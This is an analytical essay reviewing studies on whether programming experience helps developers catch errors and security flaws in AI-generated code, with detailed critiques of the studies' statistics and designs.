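People seem to do better when software supplies the input. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to find the correct version of a function among five, four of which were faulty versions written by GPT-3.5. The programmers succeeded 40% of the time. They succeeded 84% of the time when a tool first showed them two tests, each with an input and an output, asked whether the function should pass them, and removed the versions that disagreed with their answers. Some of this gain came from having fewer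 versions left to read.

Even approving a concrete test can take less understanding than it seems to. In one test, the correct answer was the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it, but when other participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed the error if the test had proposed 3.

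Another solution is to have a machine check the assertions first. In a user study reported in *Viverra* (2026), crowdworkers tended to answer questions about programs more accurately and more quickly when the code came with comments that automatic tools had verified, so they did not have to decide whether the comments were true. But such tools only check that an assertion is true of the program, so someone still has to decide whether the program does what the user wanted.

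### Experience and accuracy

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, experience writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. They suggest that programmers at every level could use help reading postconditions.

This finding deserves serious weight because students and professionals did the same task, and the scoring penalised needless rejections as well as missed errors. The researchers also asked about experience with assertions in particular, whereas most studies of program comprehension record only general experience. The result is consistent with the experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which years of programming did not predict who found a security flaw. If people with ten years of experience caught twice the share of wrong assertions that people with two years did, this experiment would probably have shown it.

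This result is much weaker evidence that experience makes no difference at all. The researchers had registered their hypotheses about comments in advance, but the analysis of experience was exploratory. The paper gives no effect size or margin of error for any of the four factors. *Replication of null results*, a statistics paper, explains that a non-significant result is more ambiguous when a study has less power to detect an effect. To show that an effect is absent, researchers need a method designed for that purpose, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a stated margin.

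The sample also contained few people with long careers. The average age was 27, the oldest participant was 42, and most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience. The experiment therefore mostly compared people early in their careers with people slightly further along, and it provides little evidence about programmers with twenty years of experience.

Each participant also judged few assertions. A rough calculation suggests that, if the 86 participants had been split evenly into junior and senior halves, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 percentage points in overall accuracy, or about 15 points in the share of wrong assertions caught. Differences between people and between functions would raise these thresholds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of five points.

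Overall accuracy can also hide a difference in caution, as with the two reviewers who were both right 88% of the time. If senior programmers rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect assertions, researchers would notice only by testing separately whether experience affects hits and whether it affects false alarms.

The ten people who thought aloud did better than the main group. They got 39 of their 50 verdicts right, compared with the 28 or so they would have got at the main group's success rates for the same five functions. Nine of the ten had more than five years of experience, which might have helped. Having to explain their reasoning to a researcher may also have made them more careful. With only ten people, there is no way to tell which of these mattered.

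## Two studies of experience and security flaws

A program with a security flaw can do everything its users ask, so trying it out will not reveal the flaw. Many people expect experienced developers to notice such flaws. In the briefing paper *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026) write that experienced developers have the knowledge to spot insecure AI suggestions, while novices may not. They cite an earlier interview study for this claim, not a test.

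*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Two studies from 2026 followed up by testing whether experience protects developers. Both assessed the code that people produced with AI help, but participants were not asked to accept or reject a finished change, so there is no hit rate or false alarm rate for either study.

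### Years of programming and secure code

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited developers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. After excluding 30 people who had used the wrong tools, they had 159 participants, 53 in each of three groups. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's chat assistant Gemini, and one used the paid version, which ran on a different model. Participants had between 1 and 40 years of programming experience (average 6.5, median 5).

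Each participant completed a small Python website where users keep a list of links. They wrote the code for registering, logging in, adding a link and deleting one, which took the median participant two hours. They were asked to pay attention to security, but the instructions did not name any flaws.

Two researchers checked every submission for five common flaws and gave it one point for each flaw it didn't have. They counted only the 138 programs that worked. The table shows the share of those programs with each flaw.

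| Flaw | What it allows | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Someone who steals the database can recover the passwords | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | Someone can enter database commands into an input field | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | One user's input can run as code in another user's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | Another website can make a logged-in user's browser send unwanted requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |
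| Improper input validation | The program accepts input that it should refuse | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, so a typical program had three of the five flaws. Most of the points came from storing passwords safely and preventing SQL injection.

To estimate the effect of experience, Jost and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. In simplified form, it is

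$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 E + b_2 G + \dots$$

where p is the chance of avoiding a flaw, E is years of programming and G is the use of Gemini. (The real model treats the two versions of Gemini separately. It also includes security experience, confidence in one's security skills, and workload.) The researchers measured E in standard deviations, a unit of spread that came to about five years in this sample. The estimate of b₁ corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.23, so about five more years of programming went with 23% higher odds of avoiding a flaw.

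The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The average participant avoided about 41% of the flaws, which gives odds of 0.41/0.59, or 0.69. Multiplying by 1.23, the odds ratio for five extra years of experience, gives odds of 0.85, or a chance of 46%. Five extra years were associated with an improvement of about five percentage points, or a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.05 to 1.45, so the improvement could plausibly be as small as one percentage point or as large as nine.

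The paper gives the odds ratio as 1.43 in one passage but 1.23 in the table of results. The lower figure fits better with the weak raw correlation of 0.2 between experience and score. One participant had 40 years of experience, almost seven standard deviations above the average. An outlier that extreme can noticeably shift an estimate, and the paper doesn't report the result without that participant.

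Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot compensate for the expertise of experienced developers, but their estimates don't support so strong a claim. The odds ratio for paid Gemini compared with no AI was 1.54, about what their statistical model predicts for ten extra years of programming. The difference between the paid Gemini and no-AI groups was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065), so Gemini may have had no effect. But the experiment can't rule out that it helped as much as ten extra years of programming, at least on a task like this one.

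### Whether experience helped in judging Gemini's output

Experienced participants may have written more secure code because they caught Gemini's mistakes, or because they write more secure code anyway. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether experience made a bigger difference with Gemini than without it.

Suppose that, without AI, newer developers average 1.6 points and experienced ones 2.1. If Gemini raises both averages by 0.4, the experienced developers are still half a point ahead, and their ordinary skill at writing secure code is enough to explain the lead. If their lead grows to a full point with Gemini, they are getting something from the tool that newer developers are not. Statisticians call this an interaction, and testing for one means adding a term to the model:

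$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 E + b_2 G + b_3 (E \times G) + \dots$$

Jost and colleagues did not include the last term. Their 23% figure is an average across people who used Gemini and people who had no AI output to evaluate, so it is not evidence that experience helps anyone review AI-written code.

The sample was also too small for the test. Judging by the published margin of error, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the odds ratio for experience was at least about 1.6 times as large with Gemini as without it. Even a clear interaction would leave its cause uncertain, because experienced developers might write better prompts rather than check Gemini's code better. The researchers saw only the final submissions, not the prompts or the suggestions that people rejected.

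Eleven participants in the Gemini groups described using their own knowledge or experience to assess its suggestions, and Jost and colleagues suggest that this might help explain their result. It may have happened, but the result doesn't need it. An experiment from before these tools existed, *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (2017), had already found that security differed with years of experience among 307 programmers. (Not every earlier study agrees. In one that Jost and colleagues cite, on how students store passwords, years of Java made no significant difference.)

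### Security experience and overconfidence

In the Gemini study, participants who reported security experience scored lower on average than those who reported none. The 82 with some experience averaged 1.95 points, and the 56 without any averaged 2.20.

The label covers very different backgrounds. Of the 159 participants, 45 had taken a security course and 42 had built security features or applications, but only three had a security degree and ten had worked at security companies. The model treats all of them alike, so someone who once took a short course counts the same as a professional, and nobody tested what either knew.

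The difference could easily be due to chance, since the odds ratio in the results table is 0.77 with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.10, which includes 1. The text gives slightly different figures, which are closer to significance but still not significant. The 2017 experiment found no significant effect of self-reported security background either.

Jost and colleagues nonetheless explain the trend by suggesting that people who feel sure of their security skills may expect to make fewer mistakes and so pay less attention. This is plausible in general, and participants did overrate their work. All three groups rated the security of their solutions above 5 out of 7 on average, although the typical program had three of the five flaws. But overconfidence would explain the trend only if people with security experience were more overconfident than the rest, and there is little sign of that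 in the published figures.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about their confidence in their ability to develop secure software. If confidence made people careless, the most confident should have scored clearly worse. Their scores were only slightly lower, and the difference was far from significant (odds ratio 0.92, p = 0.35). The model also controls for confidence when estimating the effect of security experience. If confidence explained that effect, controlling for it should bring the odds ratio closer to 1, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 is a little further from 1 than the roughly 0.81 calculated from the raw averages. These results count against overconfidence as an explanation but don't refute it, because the questionnaire doesn't directly measure overconfidence, and some confident people are right to be confident.

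The pattern across the three groups is harder to reconcile with general carelessness.

| Average security score | No security experience | Some security experience |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Free Gemini | 2.12 | 2.04 |
| Paid Gemini | 2.68 | 2.00 |

Without AI, the two averages were almost identical, which counts against overconfidence as the explanation, since overconfident people should also be careless when they write code by hand. Nearly all of the gap comes from the group with paid Gemini. Perhaps people with some security training overruled good suggestions, while people with none accepted them. One participant changed the placeholder that Gemini had used in a database query, thinking it was wrong, and later discovered that Gemini had been right. In a code review, this would be a false alarm. Another admitted to trusting Gemini's code because they didn't know enough to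 judge it, which would have worked well wherever the code was better than their own.

This is also a guess, and the samples are small. The paid group had 19 people without security experience and 31 with it. A rough calculation from the published averages and variances suggests that the gap between participants with and without security experience differed between the AI and no-AI conditions by only about one standard error, which often happens by chance. Jost and colleagues asked participants what share of Gemini's suggestions they had adopted, but report the answers only by version of Gemini (57% for free and 56% for paid). Splitting the answers by security experience would be a simple way to check whether one group deferred more than the other.

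### Developers who started before and after AI tools

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared developers by when they entered the profession. They interviewed 15 software engineers about security and AI, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025.

The "pre-AI" cohort had six people, who were supposed to have started work before 2022. The "AI-era" cohort had four, who had trained before AI tools were common but started work in 2022 or 2023, as the tools spread. The "AI-native" cohort had five, who had trained with AI and started work in 2024 or later. One of these five skipped the coding session, leaving four in that cohort.

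Participants chose one of three small tasks: writing the part of a web service that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, or repairing an upload function that sometimes put files in the wrong user's folder. One person did all three. The instructions did not mention security, because the researchers wanted to see whether people would think of it themselves. However, the participants had just spent about half an hour discussing security.

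Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One was an AI-era engineer with about two years of experience who had chosen the profile task. The agent's code took the user's ID from the incoming request, so anyone could send somebody else's ID and change that person's profile. She saw at once that nothing checked who was making the request. The code was unsafe even though it followed the task description, which had put the ID in the request.

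The other was a pre-AI engineer who repaired the upload function and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised the risk of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a system with requests. He said he had not thought of it. Asking was a good habit, but because the agent found the problem, only one person in the study is known to have found an unstated flaw by reading the code.

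One of the six pre-AI developers and one of the four AI-era developers caught a security flaw, while none of the four AI-native developers did. Bappy and colleagues conclude that cohort did not reliably predict security performance. That fairly describes their sessions, but with only two successes, they could not have reached any other conclusion. If cohort made no difference, both successes would still fall in a given group of four about 7% of the time, so even the most lopsided result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

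The participants also faced different problems. Two of the six pre-AI developers chose only to set up a new project, which probably had fewer security flaws to notice than the profile task. The researchers had not planted any defects, and an agent can write different code each time, so two people who chose the same task may have seen different flaws. One participant said he was satisfied with the code for a research session but would not have been at work.

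The cohorts were also less distinct than their names suggest. Three of the six pre-AI developers had only two or three years of experience, according to the paper's table of participants. The researchers recruited between November 2025 and January 2026, when anyone who had started before 2022 and worked continuously should have had about four. Some may have taken breaks, or the table may count years differently. Nobody in the study had more than five years of experience.

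In the interviews, more experienced engineers named types of vulnerability more precisely, while junior engineers more often described security as something to catch in review. Yet hardly anyone used this knowledge when instructing the agent. The paper says in one place that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt and in another that 12 did not. Bappy and colleagues argue that developers used to think about security while writing code and now leave it for review, where it competes with deadlines.

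The two participants' success suggests that specific security knowledge and a habit of checking matter more than seniority. This fits the experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which people who actively thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own code were more likely to find a flaw in someone else's. But two people are too few to establish why they succeeded. One pre-AI engineer in the study read security blogs and practised with hacking exercises, which he said helped him recognise flaws in AI output. He still caught nothing unstated in his session, although he had chosen the debugging task, which may have given him less to find.

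### How far the results conflict

A third experiment from 2026 distinguishes working code from secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without any AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox with the owner's permission, using the OAuth standard.

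Everyone completed the connection task. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Developers with more programming experience were more likely to succeed, as were those who had used the same tools before. However, no implementation of either task was fully secure, whatever the developer's background. In the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could impersonate the server.

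When everyone misses a flaw, experience cannot predict who will catch it. Almost everyone missed cross-site request forgery in the Gemini study, where about 95% of programs were vulnerable to it. General experience may help mainly with well-known flaws, such as insecure password storage, that developers are likely to have seen before. Jost and colleagues could check this by estimating the effect of experience on each flaw, but they report only its effect on the total score.

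Mousavi and colleagues also tested whether an engineer could make up for missing knowledge by asking the AI for a security review. They reopened 38 of the saved Copilot conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. In the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code used an outdated encryption standard or named no version. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. In the OAuth task, it did not mention several of the most serious omissions. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and current models would probably find more. But a developer who asks for a review still needs some way of knowing whether it found every problem.

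| | Jost and colleagues | Bappy and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose work counted | 138 | 14 | 44 |
| Measure of experience | Years of programming, from 1 to 40 | Three cohorts by starting date, all with 1 to 5 years | Programming experience and use of the same tools |
| AI system | None, or a chat assistant | A coding agent | None, or Copilot |
| Task | Four functions of a website, about two hours | Usually one short task of the participant's choice | Two security functions, up to two hours |
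| Told to attend to security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measure of security | Five flaws, present or absent | Whether the person caught an unstated flaw | A list of known mistakes |
| Relation to experience | Small and positive | None visible | None visible |

The results of the first two studies are compatible, though they appear to conflict. The pre-AI developers had on average just over two years more experience than the AI-native ones. According to the model in the Gemini study, that would raise the chance of avoiding a flaw by only two or three percentage points. A study of 14 people could not detect a difference that small. Similarly, Kaufman and Murali's null result for assertions does not rule out a modest effect.

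Cohort is also hard to separate from years of experience in a study at a single point in time. In 2025, every AI-native developer was also a beginner, so if they had done much worse, lack of practice would have explained it as well as learning with AI. Researchers would need to compare AI-native developers who have reached five years of experience with pre-AI developers who were tested at the same stage, on the same code. Until someone does that, the cohort result is weak evidence about how training with AI affects a developer's ability to review.

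## An experiment on finding errors in self-written, generated and unseen code

Programming skill usually grows with years of experience, so a study that records only one can't separate their effects. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) recorded both for 35 people who searched short Java programs for seeded defects. People who rated themselves as better programmers found defects faster, but among people with the same self-rating, those with more years of professional experience were slower.

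The researchers were studying a different question, whether developers understand code they produced with AI as well as code they wrote themselves. Each participant therefore looked for errors in one program they had written alone, one they had produced with a chat assistant, and one they had never seen. A reviewer of a coding agent's pull request is in much the same position as a participant searching the unseen program.

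### How the experiment worked

The participants were students, academics and professional developers who all knew at least basic Java. Each of the three tasks called for a single Java method, or function. One method removed a line break from the end of a text, another turned percentages into grades, and the third calculated invoices based on customer type and order size. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, so no condition always had the easiest task.

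At first, participants only read the task description for the unseen program. They wrote the other two programs and had to revise each until it passed the researchers' tests. This took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds without AI and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant. The researchers did not mention the later search for defects, because participants who expected it might have studied their code unusually closely.

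The experimenter then put four defects into each of the two programs a participant had produced. The unseen program had five, so nobody could rely on a fixed number. Participants saw the task description, an example and the code, and marked every place they thought was wrong. They could not run the code or look anything up.

The assistant was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model from 2025, which the researchers ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. In their trials, it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts. Participants who used the assistant for that task probably had to engage with the code more than they would with a current model. Oertel and colleagues point out that developers using a stronger model could understand the code less, because they would correct less of it, or more, because it might be closer to what they expected.

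### Three kinds of defect

Oertel's group took inspiration from muJava, a tool that makes small changes, or mutations, to Java programs. *Description of muJava's Method-level Mutation Operators* (Ma and Offutt, 2005) lists mutations such as replacing one comparison or arithmetic operator with another. The group used five types of mutation, and every altered program still compiled.

The task about line breaks comes from `chomp`, a method in a Java library that the Apache Software Foundation publishes. With simpler names, its main part works like this:

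```java
int end = text.length() - 1;
char last = text.charAt(end);
if (last == '\n') {
    if (text.charAt(end - 1) == '\r') end--;
} else if (last != '\r') {
    end++;
}
return text.substring(0, end);
```

A line break can be the character `\n`, the character `\r`, or the pair `\r\n`. The method returns the text before the position `end`, which starts at the last character, so it removes one character by default. If the text ends in the pair, `end` moves back by one and the method removes both characters. If the text doesn't end in a line break, `end` moves forward by one and the method removes nothing.

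These changes illustrate three of the five types:

| Type of mutation | Original | Altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by one | `text.charAt(end - 1)` | `text.charAt(end)` | `abc\r\n` becomes `abc\r` |
| Altered condition | `last != '\r'` | `last == '\r'` | `abc` becomes `ab` |
| Altered control flow | `else if` | `if` | `abc\n` keeps its line break |

The first change causes an error only if the text ends in the two-character line break. The third removes `else`, so the last check runs even after the method has found `\n`. Since `\n` is not `\r`, the position moves forward and the line break stays.

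All of these are logic errors within a few lines, so the experiment doesn't test whether people notice missing security checks or conflicts with code in other files.

### Results for the three programs

| | Self-written | Produced with the assistant | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per defect found, from the statistical model | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
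| Marks on sound code, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants missed a third of the defects in unseen code, nearly three times the share they missed in their own. In the model, finding each defect took 2.7 times as long in unseen code as in self-written code (168% longer) and 2.1 times as long as in code produced with the assistant. The paper's text gives the first difference as 268% and reverses the two conditions, but its averages show that both are errors.

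The gap between self-written code and code produced with the assistant was much smaller and less certain. Participants took 28% longer to find defects in the assistant-produced code than in their own, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.043). This added about half a minute to the search, while using the assistant had saved them about ten minutes of writing. But they also missed more defects in the assistant-produced code, and one missed defect can easily take up more than ten minutes.

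Participants made about one wrong mark for every two people on unseen code, compared with roughly one for every ten on each of the other programs. The increase suggests that people were guessing more, or misreading more, when the code was new to them. The shares in the table's last row are not false alarm rates, however, because every program here was defective.

The unseen condition was in one respect easier than real code review. Participants knew that each program contained several defects, and finding any one of the five would be enough to reject a change. If reviewers had an independent 67% chance of detecting each defect, fewer than one in 200 would miss all five. If there were only one defect, a third of them would miss it and approve the change.

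An AI model wrote the unseen code for the grading and invoice tasks. One participant said they found the unseen program easier than their generated one because people write more understandable code, but an AI had written both.

Someone who directs a coding agent may know little more about the code than an outside reviewer. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of 33 students who worked with agents, the median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it. Fifteen had read 20% or less. Participants in Oertel's experiment had to insert the chat assistant's code into the program themselves and got a failing example whenever it didn't work, so they probably knew their generated code better than many users of agents do.

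### The advantage of having written the code

Much of the advantage came from memory. When asked after the search how they had found each defect, participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of those in self-written programs and 34.3% of those in programs produced with the assistant.

In a rough calculation that excludes the remembered defects, participants found about 76% of the defects in self-written code and 72% in code produced with the assistant, not far above the 67% for unseen code. The calculation probably understates how well participants understood their own programs, because they would have found some of the remembered defects by reasoning anyway.

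Memory helped because the experimenter had altered programs that already worked. Someone who remembered writing `!=` could see that the line now contained `==`. When developers make their own mistakes, they write the wrong version believing it is right, so the 88.5% doesn't measure how many of their own bugs they catch. Agents' real errors are also there from the start, so even the person who gave the instructions has no correct version to remember.

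*Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* (2023) tested whether people overlook more mistakes in their own prose than in other people's, which might happen if familiarity makes errors harder to see. Neither of its two experiments found a significant effect, so there is no strong reason to expect one in code.

The design may also have exaggerated the benefit of writing code by hand. People generally remember material better if they produced it themselves, but *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* reports that this advantage is about twice as large when the same people produce some items and read others, possibly because they pay more attention to the items they have to produce. Everyone in Oertel's experiment both wrote and generated code, so the gap between someone who always writes code and someone who always generates it could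 be smaller than the experiment found.

Participants searched their programs soon after writing them, and much of this memory would fade in ordinary work. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers how well they still knew a file they had worked on. Using the answers about files edited only once, they fitted the forgetting curve

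$$R = e^{-t/65}$$

where R is the share of familiarity that remains after t days. Half is gone after about 45 days. The figures come from developers' own estimates, and people who had edited a file repeatedly tended to know it better. Someone who comes back after several months to a method they wrote once may be close to the unseen condition.

Writing the code may also teach people where to look for defects, and they may remember this longer than the code's exact wording. Five participants believed that their own programming errors had taught them this. One said they had "already made the mistakes, and then you knew what to look out for." This is plausible, since someone who once forgot the two-character line break will probably check for it. However, the researchers did not compare people who had made such errors with people who hadn't, so the only evidence is what these five said.

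Participants who relied heavily on the assistant had less opportunity to learn in this way. Ten admitted to checking its code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done." In an exploratory analysis, people who kept more of the assistant's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find defects in the resulting program. This way of working might have slowed them down, or people who found the task difficult might have copied more.

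Participants could judge their own understanding to some extent. Before the search, 12 of the 33 participants with analysable ratings said they understood their self-written program better than the generated one, 3 said the opposite, and 18 rated both the same. Each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per defect. By contrast, the programmers who judged assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Programmers may find it easier to judge how well they understand a program than whether a particular verdict they give is correct.

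### Opposite results for years and proficiency

To estimate the effects of experience and proficiency, Oertel's group fitted a model to all 105 searches. In simplified form, it is

$$\ln T = b_0 + 0.052\,E - 0.467\,P + \dots$$

where T is the number of seconds per defect found, E is years of professional programming (with part-time work counted as half), and P is the participant's rating of their general programming proficiency from 1 to 5. The other terms cover the condition, the task, the order, whether the session was remote, self-rated skill with Java and with language models, and remaining differences between individuals. Participants gave their ratings before they started, so their performance could not have influenced them.

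The model predicts the logarithm of time per defect, so each coefficient corresponds to a percentage change in the time itself. One more year raises the predicted time by about 5% (e^0.052 = 1.053), and one more step of proficiency lowers it by about 37% (e^−0.467 = 0.627).

Each figure compares people who are the same on every other variable in the model. Suppose a developer with two years of experience rates her proficiency at 4 and needs 40 seconds per defect. The model predicts 67 seconds for a developer with 12 years of experience who also rates himself at 4, and 42 seconds if he rates himself at 5. One step of proficiency offsets about nine years of experience, so if developers typically move up one step every nine years, the model predicts almost no difference between junior and senior developers overall.

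The 5% figure describes people who have more experience than others but don't consider themselves any better. They may have learned more slowly, or spent many of those years on work that involved little reading of code. The figure therefore doesn't mean that developers get worse at finding errors as their careers go on.

Holding proficiency constant also removes the main way in which experience should help. If ten years of practice make someone a better programmer, and better programmers find defects faster, that benefit shows up in the coefficient for proficiency. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes the "Table 2 fallacy", the mistake of reading every coefficient in such a model as a separate effect that can be compared with the others. When one variable affects the outcome through another, adjusting for the second hides part of the first one's effect.

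A correlation between the two predictors can even reverse the sign of a weak effect. In the experiment by Peitek and colleagues, years of professional programming had a correlation of 0.14 with performance, and participants' ratings of themselves against their peers had one of 0.59. When all three variables are in standard deviations, the coefficient for years in a model with both predictors is

$$\beta_E = \frac{r_{EY} - r_{PY}\,r_{EP}}{1 - r_{EP}^2}$$

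where r is the correlation between two variables, E is years, P is self-rating and Y is performance. If years and self-rating had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the coefficient would be (0.14 − 0.59 × 0.5) / 0.75, or about −0.21. Years would seem to harm performance, although on their own they went with slightly better performance. The sign changes as soon as the correlation between the predictors exceeds 0.24. A correlation of that size is realistic, since *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* found at least a moderate one between years of programming and self-rated expertise in two of its samples.

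Statisticians call this suppression. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* notes that it always happens when one of two correlated predictors is uncorrelated with the outcome. If years of experience were uncorrelated with how fast people find defects, a model that also included proficiency could still give years a non-zero coefficient.

Oertel's group checked for multicollinearity, which occurs when predictors are so closely correlated that the model can hardly separate their effects, and found no problem. *When suppressor effects may reflect multicollinearity artifacts* describes an extreme case, a study of 20 clay pigeon shooters whose age and years of training had a correlation of 0.93. More training was associated with better scores when considered alone, but its coefficient in the joint model was negative. The usual check would detect a correlation that high,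 but not one of 0.5, which is enough to reverse a coefficient's sign in the example from Peitek's data.

The result for self-rated Java skill is another reason for caution. Each step up in self-rating was associated with 14% *more* time per defect, although this was not significant (p = 0.082). Knowing Java better probably doesn't make people slower at finding errors in Java. More likely, general proficiency, Java skill and years of experience overlap, and the model attributed most of their shared effect to general proficiency.

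The small sample adds to the uncertainty. The 105 searches came from only 35 people, and experience differs only between people. The model estimated the effects of years of experience, three self-ratings and the place of the session from those 35, so a few people with long careers could have shifted the result. The 95% confidence interval for one more year of experience runs from about 2% to 9% more time. In a second model, which left out the unseen programs and added participants' ratings of how well they understood the code, the estimate for one more year fell to 3.3% and was no longer significant (p = 0.101). The estimate for proficiency barely changed, at 34% less time per step (p = 0.001).

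Other studies support the result for proficiency better than the result for years of experience. Self-perceived ability also predicted comprehension in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* and in Peitek's experiment, though Kaufman and Murali detected no effect of Python expertise. Neither they nor the groups led by Braz and Jost found that more years made people worse.

Time per defect is also a questionable measure of a good reviewer. Someone who finds all four defects in 160 seconds scores 40 seconds per defect, which is worse than the 30 scored by someone who finds two and stops after 60 seconds. For people who found nothing, the researchers used the total time, so giving up after 40 seconds would score the same as finding all four in 160. Experienced developers may therefore have scored worse because they read more carefully. The paper doesn't report whether they found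 a larger or smaller share of the defects, which matters more in code review than half a minute of extra reading.

The model also assumes that experience has the same effect in all three conditions. In self-written code, participants found more than half of the defects by remembering the original, and there is little reason to expect experience to help with that. It might matter more in unseen code, where people have to work out what the program does. The most relevant test for code review would be to estimate the effect of experience on the share of defects found in the unseen programs alone, although with 35 people this could detect only a large difference.

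## How experienced developers check generated code

Oertel's group timed people's searches for defects but did not study how they read the code. Other researchers have watched experienced developers check AI-written code and asked many more to describe their habits. These studies show fairly well how experienced developers check such code, but none of the researchers planted errors, so nobody knows how many the developers missed.

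### Scanning instead of reading

In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied videos of programmers building software mainly by telling an AI what to do, a practice known as vibe coding. From 35 videos on YouTube and Twitch, they chose five of a programmer thinking aloud while working on a realistic project. The five videos total about eight and a half hours and cover four projects, each by a different skilled programmer.

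These programmers rarely read generated code line by line. Most used Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent, which marks added code in green and deleted code in red. They looked at the size of the coloured blocks, then jumped to function names and the model's comments. One programmer, who was extending an app that answers questions about a codebase, accepted many changes within two seconds because he could see that they were what he wanted. At other times he slowed down, for example to check that the names the AI had used matched those in another file.

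Another programmer asked for an animated diagram showing how a coding agent works. When the AI began to build it from basic web code, he quickly felt that they were "reinventing the wheel", because he thought there should already be libraries for this. A test would not have caught the problem. He noticed it only because he knew what software usually exists, and a beginner without that knowledge would have had no reason to object, even after tracing every line correctly.

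With later changes in mind, the programmers also noted the names and components that the AI introduced, which made the next round easier to check at a glance. The programmer with the codebase app suspected that a related file would need changing, although Cursor had not suggested it.

A video outside the main analysis shows why this can matter. A user who wanted exchange rates for a range of dates asked only for historical rates. The AI added a way to pick a single date, and the user accepted it as good enough. Later the user explicitly asked for a range in another part of the app, but the new code still fetched a single date. The user blamed the earlier code, which the AI had probably imitated.

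Fast scanning fits what researchers had seen before AI-written code became common. The more effective programmers in Peitek's eye-tracking experiment skipped more of the code, and the reviewers in Wurzel Gonçalves's study compared code with a solution they already expected. But the programmers in the videos had just written the request themselves, so they knew what the change was for, while someone who opens a colleague's pull request has to work that out first.

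Sarkar and Drosos conclude that these developers mostly avoided trusting the AI too much. The videos are weak evidence for this, because nobody searched the accepted code for defects. The programmer who approved a batch of changes in two seconds may have judged them well or been lucky. Everyone in the videos had programming expertise, so the videos also can't show that scanning works better for experts.

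Having an audience probably changed how people worked, too. One programmer said he could test a piece of code "but let's just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving. Another, who runs a gaming website, planned to review even a simple new page before publishing it, and a viewer objected that code review is not vibe coding.

### Whether experts adopt less of the AI's code

Experienced developers might use less AI-written code if they are harder to convince. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) tested this in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* with 173 programmers, whose median experience was three years. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to solve a short JavaScript problem alone. They then saw a solution by ChatGPT, with or without explanatory comments, and could use as much of it as they liked to improve their own.

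The researchers measured adoption by how closely each person's final program resembled the AI's. They counted identical lines and used a plagiarism detector to compare the programs' structure. Both methods ignored comments, so copying comments couldn't raise anyone's score. The researchers measured expertise by combining participants' answers about their programming experience, JavaScript skills and familiarity with the problem's topic.

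Comments raised adoption by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.027) and influenced experts about as much as novices. Expertise had no significant effect (p = 0.253), but the estimate has a wide margin of error. Among people who saw no comments, adoption could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations lower to 0.1 higher for each additional standard deviation of expertise.

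This experiment could not test whether experts judge code better, because every AI solution was correct. In signal detection theory, suppose an expert has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0, while a novice has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a criterion of 0.75. Both would accept about 84% of sound programs, so an experiment with only sound programs would find no difference between them. The expert would reject 84% of defective programs, while the novice would reject 31%.

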